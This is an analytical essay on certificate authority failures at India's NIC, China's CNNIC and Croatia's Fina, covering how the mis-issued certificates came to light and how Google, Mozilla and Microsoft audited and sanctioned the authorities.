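CyberQ was more independent of NIC than ANSSI's auditors were of ANSSI, since it was at least a separate company. But the CCA had a conflict of interest. It decided which firms could audit its licensees and set the audit guidelines, yet it belonged to the same ministry as NIC and ran the root, which foreign browsers would accept only if the audits looked good. An auditor that failed NIC would have embarrassed the office that controlled its accreditation. Regulators normally approve auditors, but they shouldn't have a stake in the results. There is no evidence that CyberQ softened its findings.

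The CCA acted quickly on 3 July despite the shared ministry. The arrangement seems to have done more harm afterwards, when the CCA had to investigate a sister organisation and tell outsiders what it had found. According to Digital Signature News, Thomlinson complained by letter that the Indian authorities were reluctant to share the investigation report with Microsoft, whose customers were at risk. NewsClick's source said that even the government's computer emergency team, in the same ministry, couldn't get access to NIC's database, hardware and logs. The team's director-general told the reporter that he knew nothing and referred all questions to the CCA.

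The main official account is a short written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, printed in *Digital Certificates* (2014). Two members had asked what had happened, why, and how it affected users' accounts. On 4 August the minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, replied that the perpetrators had broken into the CA's systems electronically "from outside India". NIC had revoked the unauthorised certificates and now had to overhaul its technical, physical and procedural arrangements. The CCA's other licensees were advised to review their security.

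The answer doesn't mention the number of certificates, how the attacker got in, any audit or users' accounts. "From outside India" is weak evidence of who was responsible, since an attacker can route a connection through another country. NewsClick's source thought an insider was possible. The order to overhaul everything suggests either that NIC's security was bad throughout or that the investigators didn't know which part had failed. Neither the CCA nor NIC appears to have published a technical account since, so the cause remains unknown.

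### Why Firefox did not trust the Indian root

The false certificates worked only in software that accepted the CCA's root, and Microsoft's was the only root store Google knew of that included it. This exposed Internet Explorer and most other programs on Windows. Chrome on Windows also relied on Microsoft's store at the time, although Chrome's pins protected Google's own sites. Firefox was unaffected because it has its own root store, even on Windows. Chrome on other systems was also unaffected, as were Android phones and Apple's devices.

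Mozilla could have been in the same position as Microsoft. NIC applied to it in 2009, and the CCA did in 2010. Kathleen Wilson reviewed the CCA's application and found that the seven licensed CAs had dozens more under them, including 15 under MTNL and 11 under SafeScrypt. She decided that each of the seven should apply separately. Mozilla would consider the national root only after it had accepted all seven, and the root would then replace their individual entries. The CCA agreed.

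Mozilla's *CA/Subordinate CA Checklist* covers such cases under the term "super-CA", meaning a CA that signs other CAs' certificates to show that it has accredited or licensed them. The CAs directly beneath a super-CA have to apply to Mozilla themselves. Kathleen Wilson later explained to the CCA that this would let Mozilla examine each CA's practices and audit statements directly, before admission and every year afterwards.

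NIC argued that extra scrutiny was unnecessary because the CCA, the regulator, licensed a CA only after ensuring that it met the technical and operating standards in the Act. It wanted both its own certificate and the CCA's in Firefox, and warned that including the CCA's alone wouldn't help any user. A Mozilla contributor corrected this, explaining that websites normally send the intermediate certificates a browser needs. Under Mozilla's rule, a regulator's licence does not replace Mozilla's own review. The events of 2014 support that approach, because Microsoft had accepted the CCA's root and its software therefore trusted NIC's intermediates too.

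Still, Firefox's users were partly lucky, because the separate applications protected them mostly by taking so long. Mozilla had asked NIC for a better CPS rather than rejecting it, NIC had taken about two years to respond, and Kathleen Wilson had then apologised for a delay of her own. If NIC had written a few clear paragraphs about domain checks in 2010, Firefox might well have accepted it before the break-in, and those paragraphs wouldn't have kept the intruder out. After the incident, Mozilla closed NIC's application, and Wilson said any other licensee that applied would have to accept the limits Google had just announced.

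### Seven domains

Google announced on 9 July that a future version of Chrome would accept certificates under the CCA's root only for these domains and their subdomains:

- gov.in and nic.in, used by the government and NIC
- ac.in, used by universities
- rbi.org.in, the central bank
- bankofindia.co.in, a commercial bank
- ncode.in and tcs.co.in, the domains of two other licensed CAs

This name constraint was much tighter than the French one. A French-style limit to the whole of .in would have left every bank with an .in address exposed, while the seven-domain rule left only one commercial bank exposed, Bank of India. Google didn't explain its choice. The list looks like the sites that already used certificates under the root, but this is a guess.

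NIC's intermediates were already blocked, so the constraint mainly affected the other licensees, which had done nothing wrong but could no longer sell certificates that Chrome would accept for most websites. Google justified this by saying that a root CA is responsible for every certificate issued under its authority. That is harsh on a company like eMudhra, which had no say in how the CCA supervised NIC. But the CCA supervised all the licensees, and it had just given Google an incomplete list of the false certificates.

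Microsoft's response was narrower. Its July advisory removed trust from the three NIC intermediates but left the CCA's roots in place, so Internet Explorer would still accept the other licensees' certificates for any site.

### The Indian root since 2014

The CCA later told Mozilla that it had built a new hierarchy and no longer wanted the old one included. It applied again in 2019. Mozilla's *Add CCA ROOT CA India* describes a separate root for website and code-signing certificates, which licensees must issue from isolated, offline systems. This requirement would make a remote break-in much harder, so it fits the minister's account of an intrusion from abroad.

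The CCA kept its approach to audits. Its licensees' auditors came from a panel that the CCA maintained, and they reported directly to the CCA. The accountancy firm PwC had helped write the audit criteria, which the CCA said included the WebTrust requirements. Kathleen Wilson asked whether anything prevented these auditors from providing WebTrust statements. The CCA replied that WebTrust audits and seals were beyond its regulatory scope. She answered that Mozilla's policy didn't permit "equivalent" audits and that no CA in its program had one. Two firms in India were licensed to perform WebTrust audits. The CCA then said it had told its licensees to apply to Mozilla independently, and Mozilla put the root's application on hold.

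The root's standing with Microsoft is less clear. In 2019 the CCA said that Microsoft's products included two of its newer roots, and Kathleen Wilson confirmed this from the database that root programs share. But The Hindu's *IT Ministry announces cash prizes for browser*, from August 2023, reported that Windows and the major browsers had stopped trusting the CCA in July 2014 and still didn't accept its licensees. The report is wrong about Firefox, which had never trusted the CCA, and it conflicts with the 2019 record on Windows. It is probably right that, as a result, Indian websites, including the government's, mostly buy their certificates from foreign CAs.

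In August 2023 the Indian IT ministry tried to get around the browser makers by launching a contest, with prizes of about 34 million rupees, to develop an Indian browser with the CCA's root built in. The contest's website used a certificate from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA in California. MediaNama's *Why is India’s IT Ministry Keen On Developing an Indigenous Web Browser?* (2023) connected the plan to the 2014 incident and suggested first working out why browsers distrusted Indian CAs. The Controller, Arvind Kumar, stressed that about a billion rupees a year was going abroad for certificates.

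One of the CCA's licensees, eMudhra, did get into the major browsers, with a hierarchy separate from its Indian signature business, but its record complicates the argument for standard audits. In October 2026 Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft blocked eight of its intermediate certificates because anyone could have worked out their private keys in seconds. According to Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes*, one of the secret numbers behind the keys, which should have been random and about 116 digits long, was 4. eMudhra had generated the keys on 30 April 2025, and under the Forum's rules an audit report covering that date was due no later than the end of July 2026. An independent researcher reported the weak keys to the browser makers in October.

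## China, 2015: CNNIC and the MCS Holdings intermediate

In March 2015, staff at the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) knowingly signed an unrestricted intermediate certificate for Mideast Communication Systems, an Egyptian company also known as MCS Holdings. Within about a day, an MCS firewall was using it to make false certificates for Google's domains.

CNNIC, the registry for .cn domains, had two roots in the major root stores. One was for extended validation (EV) certificates, which require a fuller check of the applicant's identity. Mozilla's old draft on government CAs placed CNNIC under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but Mozilla's 2015 analysis of the incident describes it as a non-profit administered by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state body that regulates the Chinese internet. CNNIC was therefore linked to the state, although it sold certificates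 to the public much as a company would.

CNNIC's connection to the state made people suspicious. *Consequences of mis-issuance under CNNIC* (Barnes, 2015) opened a debate on Mozilla's policy forum. One participant recalled claims that CNNIC was an agent of the Chinese military and asked how anyone could know the false certificates weren't intentional. Gervase Markham replied that Mozilla didn't act against a CA on assertions alone. Nothing in the debate suggests that the Cyberspace Administration was involved.

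### The test certificate

MCS approached CNNIC early in 2015 because it wanted to run its own CA. An Yin, who managed CNNIC's certificate products, said the two had agreed on a two-week intermediate certificate for testing. CNNIC had never signed one for an outside organisation. The contract allowed MCS to issue certificates only for domains that MCS had registered.

The certificate didn't contain that limit. It restricted the purposes for which MCS could issue certificates, but not the names. Kurt Roeckx, a forum participant, asked why CNNIC hadn't used a name constraint, and the answer was that CNNIC's software couldn't produce one. With a constraint to MCS's own domains, browsers should have rejected anything the firewall signed for Google. (There was some doubt about an old field, the common name, which the standard's name constraints don't cover. Markham believed that Firefox applied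 them to it anyway.)

MCS generated the key on a Palo Alto Networks firewall, using its built-in CA function. Kathleen Wilson understood that MCS had planned to move the key to its CA server later. But the firewall was also set up to intercept traffic. MCS started its test on Thursday 19 March, and over the Egyptian weekend one of its engineers browsed the web with Chrome from behind the firewall. Chrome's key pinning exposed the certificates the firewall made for Google's sites.

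Langley (2015), in *Maintaining digital certificate security*, dates Google's discovery to Friday 20 March. Google blocked the intermediate in Chrome and alerted CNNIC and the other browser makers. On Sunday CNNIC explained the contract to Google and told Kathleen Wilson, before she asked, that it had revoked the certificate.

Accounts of the certificate's validity period differ. Mozilla (2015) first announced two weeks. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome at Google, then gave 23 days, and Mozilla used his figure in its final analysis. But the dates that Markham copied from the certificate run from 19 March to 3 April, which is 15 days. The shorter figure is probably right, because MCS reported receiving the certificate and starting its test on the same day. The difference does not affect the later argument about audits.

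Grooten (2015), in *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store*, argued that the quick discovery and Google's handling of it showed that the CA system corrects its errors well in practice. That is a fair view of Google's response, but the discovery was partly luck, because the engineer happened to visit pinned sites with a browser that checked the pins. Langley thought that false certificates for other sites probably existed, but nobody reported any.

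Jeremy Rowley, another forum participant, suggested that mandatory Certificate Transparency would have exposed the problem much sooner. Markham doubted it, because the intermediate wouldn't have looked like a mis-issuance to someone reading a log, and Google had found the firewall's certificates almost immediately.

### A broken contract or a lack of guidance

CNNIC blamed MCS for breaking the contract. MCS called the incident a "human mistake" and, according to CIO's *Egyptian company says rogue Google SSL certificates were a mistake*, deleted the certificates once CNNIC notified it. But MCS also told Mozilla that CNNIC had given it no instructions on how to hold the key of an unrestricted intermediate, so it had picked what it thought was its most secure system, a firewall that could intercept traffic.

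Both accounts can be true. In a message to Mozilla's forum, Yin (2015) quoted MCS's claim that the firewall complied with FIPS, the American government's standard for cryptographic equipment. The Baseline Requirements called for level 3 of that standard. Peter Bowen, a forum participant, looked up the device and found that several of its parts had reached level 3 but its overall rating was level 2. MCS had apparently thought about where to keep the key without knowing what the rules required.

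Most of the evidence for an accident came from the two companies that stood to benefit from that explanation. Amr Farouk, MCS's managing director, offered his firewall logs as proof but said he would preserve the test lab for only two days, after which the logs might be gone. Daniel Micay, one of CNNIC's harshest critics on the forum, pointed out that logs aren't hard to fake. Langley nevertheless found the explanation "congruent with the facts". After a joint investigation, Google announced that neither it nor CNNIC believed anyone had used the false certificates outside MCS's test network.

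An accident seems the most likely explanation. Chrome's key pinning had exposed the French treasury's device 15 months earlier, so a competent eavesdropper would have avoided intercepting Chrome users' traffic, or at least their connections to Google's sites.

Yin asked Mozilla to keep CNNIC's root because the mis-issuance was "absolutely not" intentional. This was a reasonable defence of MCS but a poor one for CNNIC. As Sleevi argued, CNNIC would have broken the rules even if MCS had never put the certificate in an interception device, because signing it was the violation. Matt Palmer, another participant, thought an accident was in some ways worse than a deliberate act, since it meant the controls CNNIC claimed to have didn't work.

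### The safeguards CNNIC skipped

By 2015 Mozilla's rule that a CA must either constrain an intermediate or disclose it and have it audited was fully in force. CNNIC's software ruled out a constraint, so MCS needed to have several things in place before it could issue anything:

- a certification practice statement (CPS) of its own
- a key-generation script, which is a written procedure for creating the CA's key, with an auditor watching or reviewing a video
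- a readiness assessment, in which an auditor checks the new CA before it issues its first certificate (a full audit follows within 90 days)

MCS had none of them, and CNNIC hadn't disclosed the certificate. The only control was the contract, which CNNIC argued was enough for a test certificate. But the rules applied to every certificate that could issue others, and browsers handle a certificate the same way whether or not its name includes the word "test".

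CNNIC's CPS, version 3.03, also ruled the certificate out. It contained no procedure for signing an intermediate for anyone else. Section 7.1.2 described every certificate CNNIC issued as an end-entity certificate, which can't sign others. Section 6.2.3 stated that CNNIC didn't entrust the private keys of its root and intermediate certificates to another agency. Mozilla accepted that this last clause was ambiguous, because it might have referred only to the keys listed in the CPS, but the other two points were clear enough.

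Yin acknowledged on the forum that the CPS didn't cover outside intermediates. CNNIC had signed the intermediate before updating the CPS, which it planned to do after discussing the subject with its auditors in April 2015. Mozilla treated this as the most serious part of the case. Mozilla admits a CA largely based on its CPS, and if the CA ignores that document, neither Mozilla's review nor an auditor's comparison of conduct with the CPS is of much use.

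### Four written assurances

Mozilla had repeatedly asked CNNIC about intermediates in the questionnaires it periodically sends to every CA in its program. Each CA has to reply, and Mozilla's analysis quotes four of CNNIC's replies.

| Date of questionnaire | What Mozilla raised | CNNIC's reply |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | It might remove the root of any CA whose intermediates someone used for interception | None of its intermediates was used for this, and it had never issued one to a third party |
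| January 2013 | CAs should search their databases for intermediates that nobody should trust | It had searched and found none, and its operations conformed to the Baseline Requirements |
| July 2013 | CAs should check that no customer could use a certificate for interception | It understood that knowing mis-issuance could cost it all its roots |
| May 2014 | CAs should list their disclosed intermediates | It had three, all internal, and all its intermediates were either disclosed or constrained |

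These replies were weak evidence of what CNNIC would do next. CNNIC's inventory of outside intermediates may well have been accurate in May 2014, since Yin described the MCS intermediate as the first, but it did not protect users from a certificate that CNNIC signed ten months later. Mozilla also had no independent way to check the inventory, because outsiders may be unable to see an intermediate until someone uses it.

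Mozilla knew that self-reports could be unreliable. It sent the January 2013 questionnaire because it feared that some CAs had answered the previous one by consulting their policies instead of their databases.

At least one of CNNIC's assurances also looks wrong. In September 2012, while considering CNNIC's EV root, Mozilla recorded that CNNIC's certificates lacked the required 20 bits of random data, which make a certificate harder to forge. Sleevi counted 476 days before CNNIC resolved this in January 2014, and he regarded it as a breach of both Mozilla's and the Forum's guidelines. In the middle of that period, CNNIC declared that it conformed to the Baseline Requirements.

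The replies were more useful to Mozilla after the incident, because CNNIC could not plead ignorance. It had acknowledged in writing the ban on interception, the disclosure rule and the possible penalty. Its contract with MCS also forbade issuing certificates for other people's domains, so it plainly understood the danger.

### Would an audit have found it?

CNNIC had an outside auditor, Ernst & Young, which was due to begin the annual WebTrust audit in April 2015. Palmer asked why the auditor had missed CNNIC's poor controls, but Bowen had already pointed out that it hadn't missed the MCS certificate. The latest audit statement was dated August 2014, more than seven months before CNNIC signed that certificate.

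The harder question is whether the next audit would have caught it. Mozilla, following Sleevi, argued that there was no guarantee of this:

1. The certificate was valid for only 23 days, none of them during an audit period.
2. An auditor could therefore have found it only later, by sampling past certificates. Section 17.8 of the Baseline Requirements demanded a quarterly sample of just one certificate or 3%, so the sample would probably have missed it.
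3. Even if the certificate had turned up, it would already have expired. Many auditors might then have given a clean opinion, and Mozilla would never have heard about it.

The first step is loosely worded. Audit periods can't have gaps between them, so an audit had to cover March 2015. Mozilla must have meant that no auditors were on site at the time.

The second step relies on the wrong rule. Section 17.8 was almost certainly the earlier version of today's rule on a CA's self-audits, because it had the same figures and the same interval. CNNIC's own staff would therefore have drawn the sample, and some of them knew about the certificate because CNNIC had signed it on purpose.

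The exact odds for a random sample are easy to work out, even for a CA as small as CNNIC. Suppose a CA has issued *N* certificates, *k* of them bad, and a checker draws *n* at random. C(*N*, *n*) is the number of different samples of size *n*, and C(*N* − *k*, *n*) is the number that contain no bad certificate. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

P(found) = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

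An auditor who samples 30 of 1,000 certificates has a 3% chance of picking a bad one if there is only one, and about a 31% chance of picking at least one if there are 12. A CA that had signed 12 such intermediates would therefore probably pass.

For CNNIC, *k* was 1 because the intermediate was the only bad certificate it could have drawn. The firewall's certificates for Google were in MCS's records, not CNNIC's. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to *n*/*N*, and the size of the CA makes no difference. Google's web crawls had found 219 unexpired CNNIC certificates, and a 3% sample of those would be seven, which gives almost the same odds. Later self-audits would not have helped either, because each one samples only the certificates issued since the last.

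The true chance of a sample including MCS's certificate may have been zero. CAs draw these samples mainly to check that they have vetted websites properly, and a CA might well take them from a database of website certificates that doesn't include intermediates. In that case, even checking every certificate in the database would have missed MCS's.

But a root signs so few certificates that an outside auditor can ask for the records of every signature and read them all instead of sampling. CNNIC had also planned to discuss outside intermediates with Ernst & Young that April (though Yin mentioned this plan only after the incident), and the test certificate could easily have come up. I think the odds of discovery were well above 3%, but they depended mostly on how candid CNNIC was with its auditor.

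Mozilla's third step, about expired certificates, is a plausible guess about how auditors behave. An auditor decides whether a fault is serious enough to qualify the opinion, and a two-week test that is already over is easy to dismiss. Mozilla has since closed part of this gap by requiring a CA with a current audit report to make sure that any new intermediate appears in its next periodic report. Whether the intermediate appears is then no longer left to chance, provided the CA tells its auditor about it.

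### Choosing a sanction

Barnes opened the debate on 23 March by proposing a name constraint like the one Mozilla had imposed on the French root. He saw little point in making CNNIC improve its procedures and undergo a new audit, because a customer had made the false certificates. Markham objected that, by this reasoning, CNNIC could have done nothing to prevent the incident and so deserved no blame, and no CA could ever safely sign an intermediate for anyone else.

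Sleevi's list of violations, posted the next day, settled that point by showing how much CNNIC could have done. It also made limiting CNNIC to Chinese domains less attractive. That constraint would have reduced the damage from another mistake, but it would have done little about a CA that ignored its own CPS. It would also have affected many legitimate sites. Of the 711 names in CNNIC's certificates that Markham had from public scans and logs, 203 were under .com.

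Barnes next suggested removing the roots and temporarily trusting CNNIC's own intermediates directly, with a limit that stopped them from signing further intermediates. This would have let CNNIC continue serving websites. Markham objected that the Baseline Requirements discouraged CAs from issuing website certificates directly from a certificate in the root store. He also noted that some Firefox users had switched off CNNIC's roots, and adding the intermediates would have made their browsers trust CNNIC again without telling them.

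Several people wanted to remove the roots outright. Bowen thought this would punish websites that had chosen CNNIC in good faith, and he proposed accepting its existing certificates while refusing new ones. Google and Mozilla both eventually took versions of this approach.

Google announced on 1 April that its products would stop recognising both CNNIC roots. For a limited time, Chrome would still accept CNNIC's existing certificates if they were on a public list. Mozilla kept the roots but refused any certificate under them dated 1 April 2015 or later (*Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates*). Microsoft issued an update that removed trust only from the MCS intermediate (*Improperly Issued Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing*). In mid-April the security company Sophos (2015) found CNNIC's root still present in a fresh copy of Windows 10 and in Apple's latest updates.

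The sanctions may therefore have had little effect in China. One commenter on Mozilla's announcement wrote that most Chinese people used Internet Explorer or Chinese browsers, though he gave no figures and other commenters said they used Firefox. CNNIC could still sell certificates that worked on Windows and Apple's devices.

### Trusting the date

Mozilla's rule depended on the notBefore field, which gives the start of a certificate's validity and which CNNIC, like any CA, filled in itself before signing. CNNIC could have got around the rule in June 2015 by signing a new certificate and dating it March. Firefox couldn't have detected the false date, because the signature would have been genuine. Sleevi raised this objection as soon as Bowen suggested a cut-off date.

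Markham answered that Mozilla could deter backdating by threatening to remove the roots immediately. Removal would have forced CNNIC's customers to replace all their certificates in a hurry, and might have given them grounds to sue CNNIC. To make the threat work, Mozilla needed a way to detect backdated certificates, so it decided to ask CNNIC for a complete list of its valid certificates and publish it. If anyone later found a certificate dated before 1 April that wasn't on the list, CNNIC had either backdated it or left it out. Mozilla reserved the right to take further action in either case.

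This works well against a CA that wants to keep selling website certificates, because those are public and researchers regularly scan for them. It works less well against interception, because an eavesdropper might show a backdated certificate to a single victim who never reports it, and Firefox would accept it. CNNIC could also have backdated certificates before handing over the list and included them on it.

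Google's version was stronger because Chrome itself would check certificates against the list. A backdated certificate missing from it would fail in every copy of Chrome, whether or not anyone noticed it. For a CA of CNNIC's size, the list would add little to the browser. Bowen estimated that the serial numbers of the 219 known certificates would take up about 4 kilobytes, though he thought even that was sizeable when multiplied by millions of downloads. A large commercial CA may have millions of valid certificates, too many for a browser to list easily.

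Palmer wanted to rely on CNNIC even less. He suggested that Mozilla compile the list from public scans and logs, invite CNNIC to add whatever was missing, and remove the roots without further discussion if another certificate turned up. He also reasonably asked why breaking the original rules didn't justify immediate removal if breaking Mozilla's new conditions would.

### Four cases, four penalties

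Mozilla defended its decision by comparing CNNIC with three other CAs whose intermediates had ended up in interception devices.

| CA | What happened | Mozilla's response |
|---|---|---|
| Trustwave, commercial, 2012 | It knowingly gave a company two intermediates for intercepting traffic on the company's own network | Blocked both and gave all CAs two months to revoke any others like them, with no penalty for Trustwave |
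| TurkTrust, commercial, 2013 | It issued intermediates by mistake instead of website certificates, and a customer used one for interception | Blocked both and delayed a new root for about five months while TurkTrust had an extra audit |
| ANSSI, French government, 2013 | The treasury made an intermediate for its interception device | Blocked the treasury's intermediate and restricted the root to 13 domains |
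| CNNIC, state-linked, 2015 | It knowingly gave another company an intermediate for testing, against its own CPS | Blocked the intermediate and refused all new certificates |

Mozilla concluded that CNNIC's violations were more severe than those in any earlier case. This is easy to accept in comparison with TurkTrust, which had issued an intermediate by mistake.

Trustwave sold certificates for the purpose Mozilla strongly objected to, whereas CNNIC's contract prohibited that use. On intent alone, Trustwave looks worse, yet it suffered no penalty. The best defence of the difference is that the rules had changed. Sleevi recalled some confusion in 2012 about whether Mozilla's policy allowed such certificates, and root programs had accepted that Trustwave's reading was possible. By 2015, Mozilla had spent three years removing that doubt.

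That defence works less well for ANSSI, whose incident came almost two years after Mozilla's warning. Mozilla distinguished the two cases on the grounds that ANSSI had signed for "another part of the same organization", while CNNIC had signed for an outsider. This is generous to France. In practice, ANSSI had no more control over the treasury than CNNIC had over MCS, and the treasury's device stayed hidden behind four levels of certificates. Two other differences are more convincing. The requirement to constrain or disclose every intermediate took full effect only in May 2014, between the two incidents, and ANSSI's own policy at least allowed it to sign for ministries.

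Peter Gutmann, a security researcher, wrote on the forum that people who had originally failed to keep CNNIC out of Firefox were using the incident as a "convenient excuse" to get rid of it. He said that other CAs had sold certificates to criminals, or issued thousands for internal network names, and were still in the root store. He suggested that browsers had an informal rule against CAs that were Chinese, Arab, Persian or Turkic.

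Markham was disappointed that Gutmann had made such a serious accusation without careful analysis. He pointed out that the list of CAs that had mis-issued intermediates included an American and a French one. A certificate proves control of a domain, not the owner's honesty, so selling one to a criminal isn't necessarily a violation. The rules also still allowed internal names at the time. Palmer added drily that the informal rule must also exclude the Dutch, apparently referring to DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that browser makers had removed in 2011 after a break-in. Micay said Mozilla should enforce its rules on everyone, and its past failures were no reason to spare CNNIC.

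Micay also brought up CNNIC software that Microsoft had classified as malicious, and he connected it to censorship and surveillance. Mozilla didn't mention this software in its published reasons, and it referred to the Cyberspace Administration only as background. A private company could have committed all the violations Mozilla cited.

Gutmann's charge about nationality is therefore weak, but he was right that Mozilla had been inconsistent. Mozilla had no fixed scale of penalties, and its policy let it remove a root "at any time and for any reason". It described its response to CNNIC as one that it "could apply to any other CA in the same situation", which is not a promise to do so. The CA Security Council's *Fighting the Good Fight for Online Trust* (2015) accepted that CNNIC had broken the rules, but urged browser makers to hear all sides before passing judgment, as they had in earlier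 cases. The council had an interest in this, since its members were CAs that might one day be judged themselves.

### CNNIC's reply and the terms for a return

On 2 April CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible" and urged the company to consider users' rights and interests. It promised its existing customers that the decision wouldn't affect them. The day before, Google had praised CNNIC for its "proactive steps" and described a joint investigation, so either relations had worsened overnight or the investigation had been less friendly than Google suggested. Google had withdrawn from China in 2010 over censorship, and China had blocked Gmail in 2014, so any penalty from Google was likely to look political in Beijing.

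In a comment under Mozilla's announcement, a Chinese Firefox user argued that a browser maker worried about surveillance should also distrust American CAs, given the revelations about the American government's PRISM program. Other commenters replied that nobody had caught an American CA issuing false certificates in this way. Trustwave, an American CA, had done something close to this, which weakens their reply, though one commenter noted that Trustwave had at least admitted what it did.

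Google and Mozilla both allowed CNNIC to reapply for trust. Google required it to put all its certificates in Certificate Transparency logs before it applied, and to have suitable technical and procedural controls. Mozilla required a complete new application and might add conditions, which its forum would discuss. Barnes's plan was to remove the roots altogether if the application failed. The announcements predate any reapplication, so they don't show whether CNNIC ever regained trust.

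## Croatia, 2024–2026: Fina's test certificates for Cloudflare's address

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, Croatia's state-owned Financial Agency, signed 12 certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, an American network company. Fina could claim that it had followed its certification practice statement (CPS), unlike CNNIC, which broke its own when it signed the MCS intermediate. A paragraph of Fina's CPS allowed internal test certificates, and Fina said auditors had examined the whole CPS every year since that paragraph took effect.

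### Fina and the software that trusted it

Fina's annual report for 2025 states that the Republic of Croatia owns all of Fina and that a special statute, the Financial Agency Act, governs its legal status and activities (Fina, 2026). Fina runs payment systems, supports the state treasury and enforces debts against bank accounts. Public services brought in 60% of the revenue of its business segments. Certificates are a sideline, part of a digital segment that also includes electronic invoicing and earned 14% of total revenue, so Fina had little to lose from removal.

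Windows trusted Fina's root because Microsoft's root program included it. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the root stores of Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not include it. Fina had ETSI audits rather than an equivalent audit, so Microsoft presumably treated it like a commercial CA and let it sign certificates for any site.

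Fina had been trying to get its root certificate into Firefox since about 2018, and Mozilla recorded it as a "Government Agency". *Add Fina Root CA certificate*, by a user called pma, shows how the application stalled. Early audit statements didn't give the start and end of the audit period. Fina promised a self-assessment for October 2021 but delivered it long afterwards, saying it had been busy with other projects. Mozilla then asked for changes to the CPS, a justification of the root's value to users, and a smaller revocation list, since the existing one was over 6 megabytes. Fina never completed the process, and as with India's NIC, slow paperwork did much to protect Firefox's users.

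### Thirteen certificates

The address, 1.1.1.1, is one of several where Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver, a service that turns domain names into the numerical addresses of servers. Whoever controls a person's resolver can see which sites that person looks up and give false answers. Some devices therefore encrypt their queries and check the resolver's certificate. These devices can't look up the resolver's name before they have reached a resolver, so the certificate has to contain the numerical address.

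To exploit a false certificate for 1.1.1.1, an attacker would need its private key, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic to Cloudflare. (About 60% of the resolver's queries travel unencrypted, and an eavesdropper needs no certificate to read those.)

Youfu Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told Mozilla's policy forum about the certificates on 3 September and noted that three were still valid. Cloudflare then counted 12, issued between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025. Perincic, in Fina's report on Mozilla's bug tracker, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, counted 13 because Fina included a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. The times also match. Fina issued its last certificate six minutes after the last on Cloudflare's list, and revoked it at the minute that an outside commenter, Christopher Kunz,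 gave for the Oracle certificate's revocation.

Fina said its staff had made an error entering the address during internal tests. A typing error is hard to believe, since the 12 certificates date from ten different days over eighteen months. Staff more likely used 1.1.1.1 as a placeholder, a habit Cloudflare has often complained about in other people's labs and documentation.

The rest of Fina's explanation fits the evidence fairly well. One certificate names a fictional company, TEST D.D., and the domain names on the certificates include test1.hr and testssl.finatest.hr. Three certificates have start times of about 1 a.m. on a Sunday in Croatia, when an operator might well schedule work on a live system.

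But the dates also show that Fina's staff handled these certificates repeatedly without noticing the problem. On 6 November 2024 they revoked three within five minutes. On 18 July 2025 they revoked one, signed another four minutes later, revoked that too, and then signed a third. Five of the 12 certificates lasted less than 33 minutes, and the others stayed valid for 9 to 102 days.

Fina told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare had no way to verify this. It examined historical routing data and found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1, but it acknowledged that it probably couldn't see interception on the path between a user and its servers.

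A forum participant called Wayne soon searched Fina's unrevoked certificates and listed seven with other faults. Three contained private network addresses, one contained names without a top-level domain (finadok and spoint2013), two had spaces in their domain names and one had an underscore. The Baseline Requirements forbid all of these. Fina had confirmed in its application to Mozilla that it didn't issue certificates for private addresses or local names, much as ANSSI had.

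On 19 September Zhang pointed out that the seven certificates were still unrevoked and asked why Fina had left them out of its report. Fina answered that it had started with the most dangerous ones and was now investigating the rest. By March 2026 it still hadn't added the seven to its published count.

### Eighteen months in the public logs

Key pinning exposed the false certificates in France, India and China. In Croatia, the evidence came from Certificate Transparency logs, to which Fina had submitted its test certificates along with its other certificates. The first test certificate was publicly visible there in February 2024.

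Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice Fina's certificates, because it operates some of the logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates for their domains. But in its own words, it "failed three times". The monitor didn't raise alerts for certificates that named an IP address. Cloudflare hadn't built filters good enough to pick out suspicious certificates from the vast number issued for its names. And it hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy.

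Even direct warnings took time to reach Cloudflare's team. Someone posted about the certificates on Hacker News, a technology forum, on 1 September. Cloudflare received one report through its bug-bounty program on 2 September and another early on 3 September, but misclassified both. The team noticed Zhang's public email at 10:59 UTC that day.

ICTbusiness' *Croatian Agency Created Havoc in DNS Services* reported that the certificates went undetected for four months, but the first was more than eighteen months old when they were discovered. It also reported that two Croatian analysts, Marko Rakar and Lucijan Carić, called the case an unprecedented breach of trust.

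The logs were very useful once people looked at them. Cloudflare identified nine of the certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident. Fina's preliminary report of 4 September mentioned only 1.1.1.1, but Kunz pointed out the Oracle certificate the same day. In India, by contrast, Google could tell that the regulator's count was incomplete but had no public list to correct it with.

Cloudflare acknowledged that the logs were available partly by luck. Most DNS software, unlike browsers, doesn't require proof of logging, so an attacker could have impersonated a resolver with an unlogged certificate. Fina later said that it logged almost all its website certificates but not a special type for payment services, of which 33 were valid. Cloudflare urged root programs to make logging compulsory. Microsoft (2025) had begun shipping a list of trusted logs with Windows that June, which lets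 software check the proof but doesn't require CAs to log certificates.

Ryan Hurst, writing on Unmitigated Risk, raised the further problem that attackers can also read the logs and use them to find the CAs with the weakest controls. He considered Fina's intentions irrelevant because nobody can tell afterwards what someone did with a certificate and its key. That goes a little far, since an accidental test and a deliberate interception call for different remedies. But he was right that an innocent motive did not protect Windows users while the certificates were valid.

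### A practice statement that allowed the tests

Fina added the paragraph on test certificates to its CPS in version 1.4, on 10 June 2019. It was in section 9.17, which in the standard layout is the last section and holds miscellaneous provisions. The paragraph was still there in version 1.12, the current version at the time of the incident.

An auditor who compared Fina's conduct with its CPS could therefore have looked at a test certificate and found that Fina had followed its procedure. But the auditor also had to compare the CPS with the Baseline Requirements, and had six years to read the relevant paragraph. CNNIC's auditor, by contrast, would have had to come across one certificate from a two-week test by chance.

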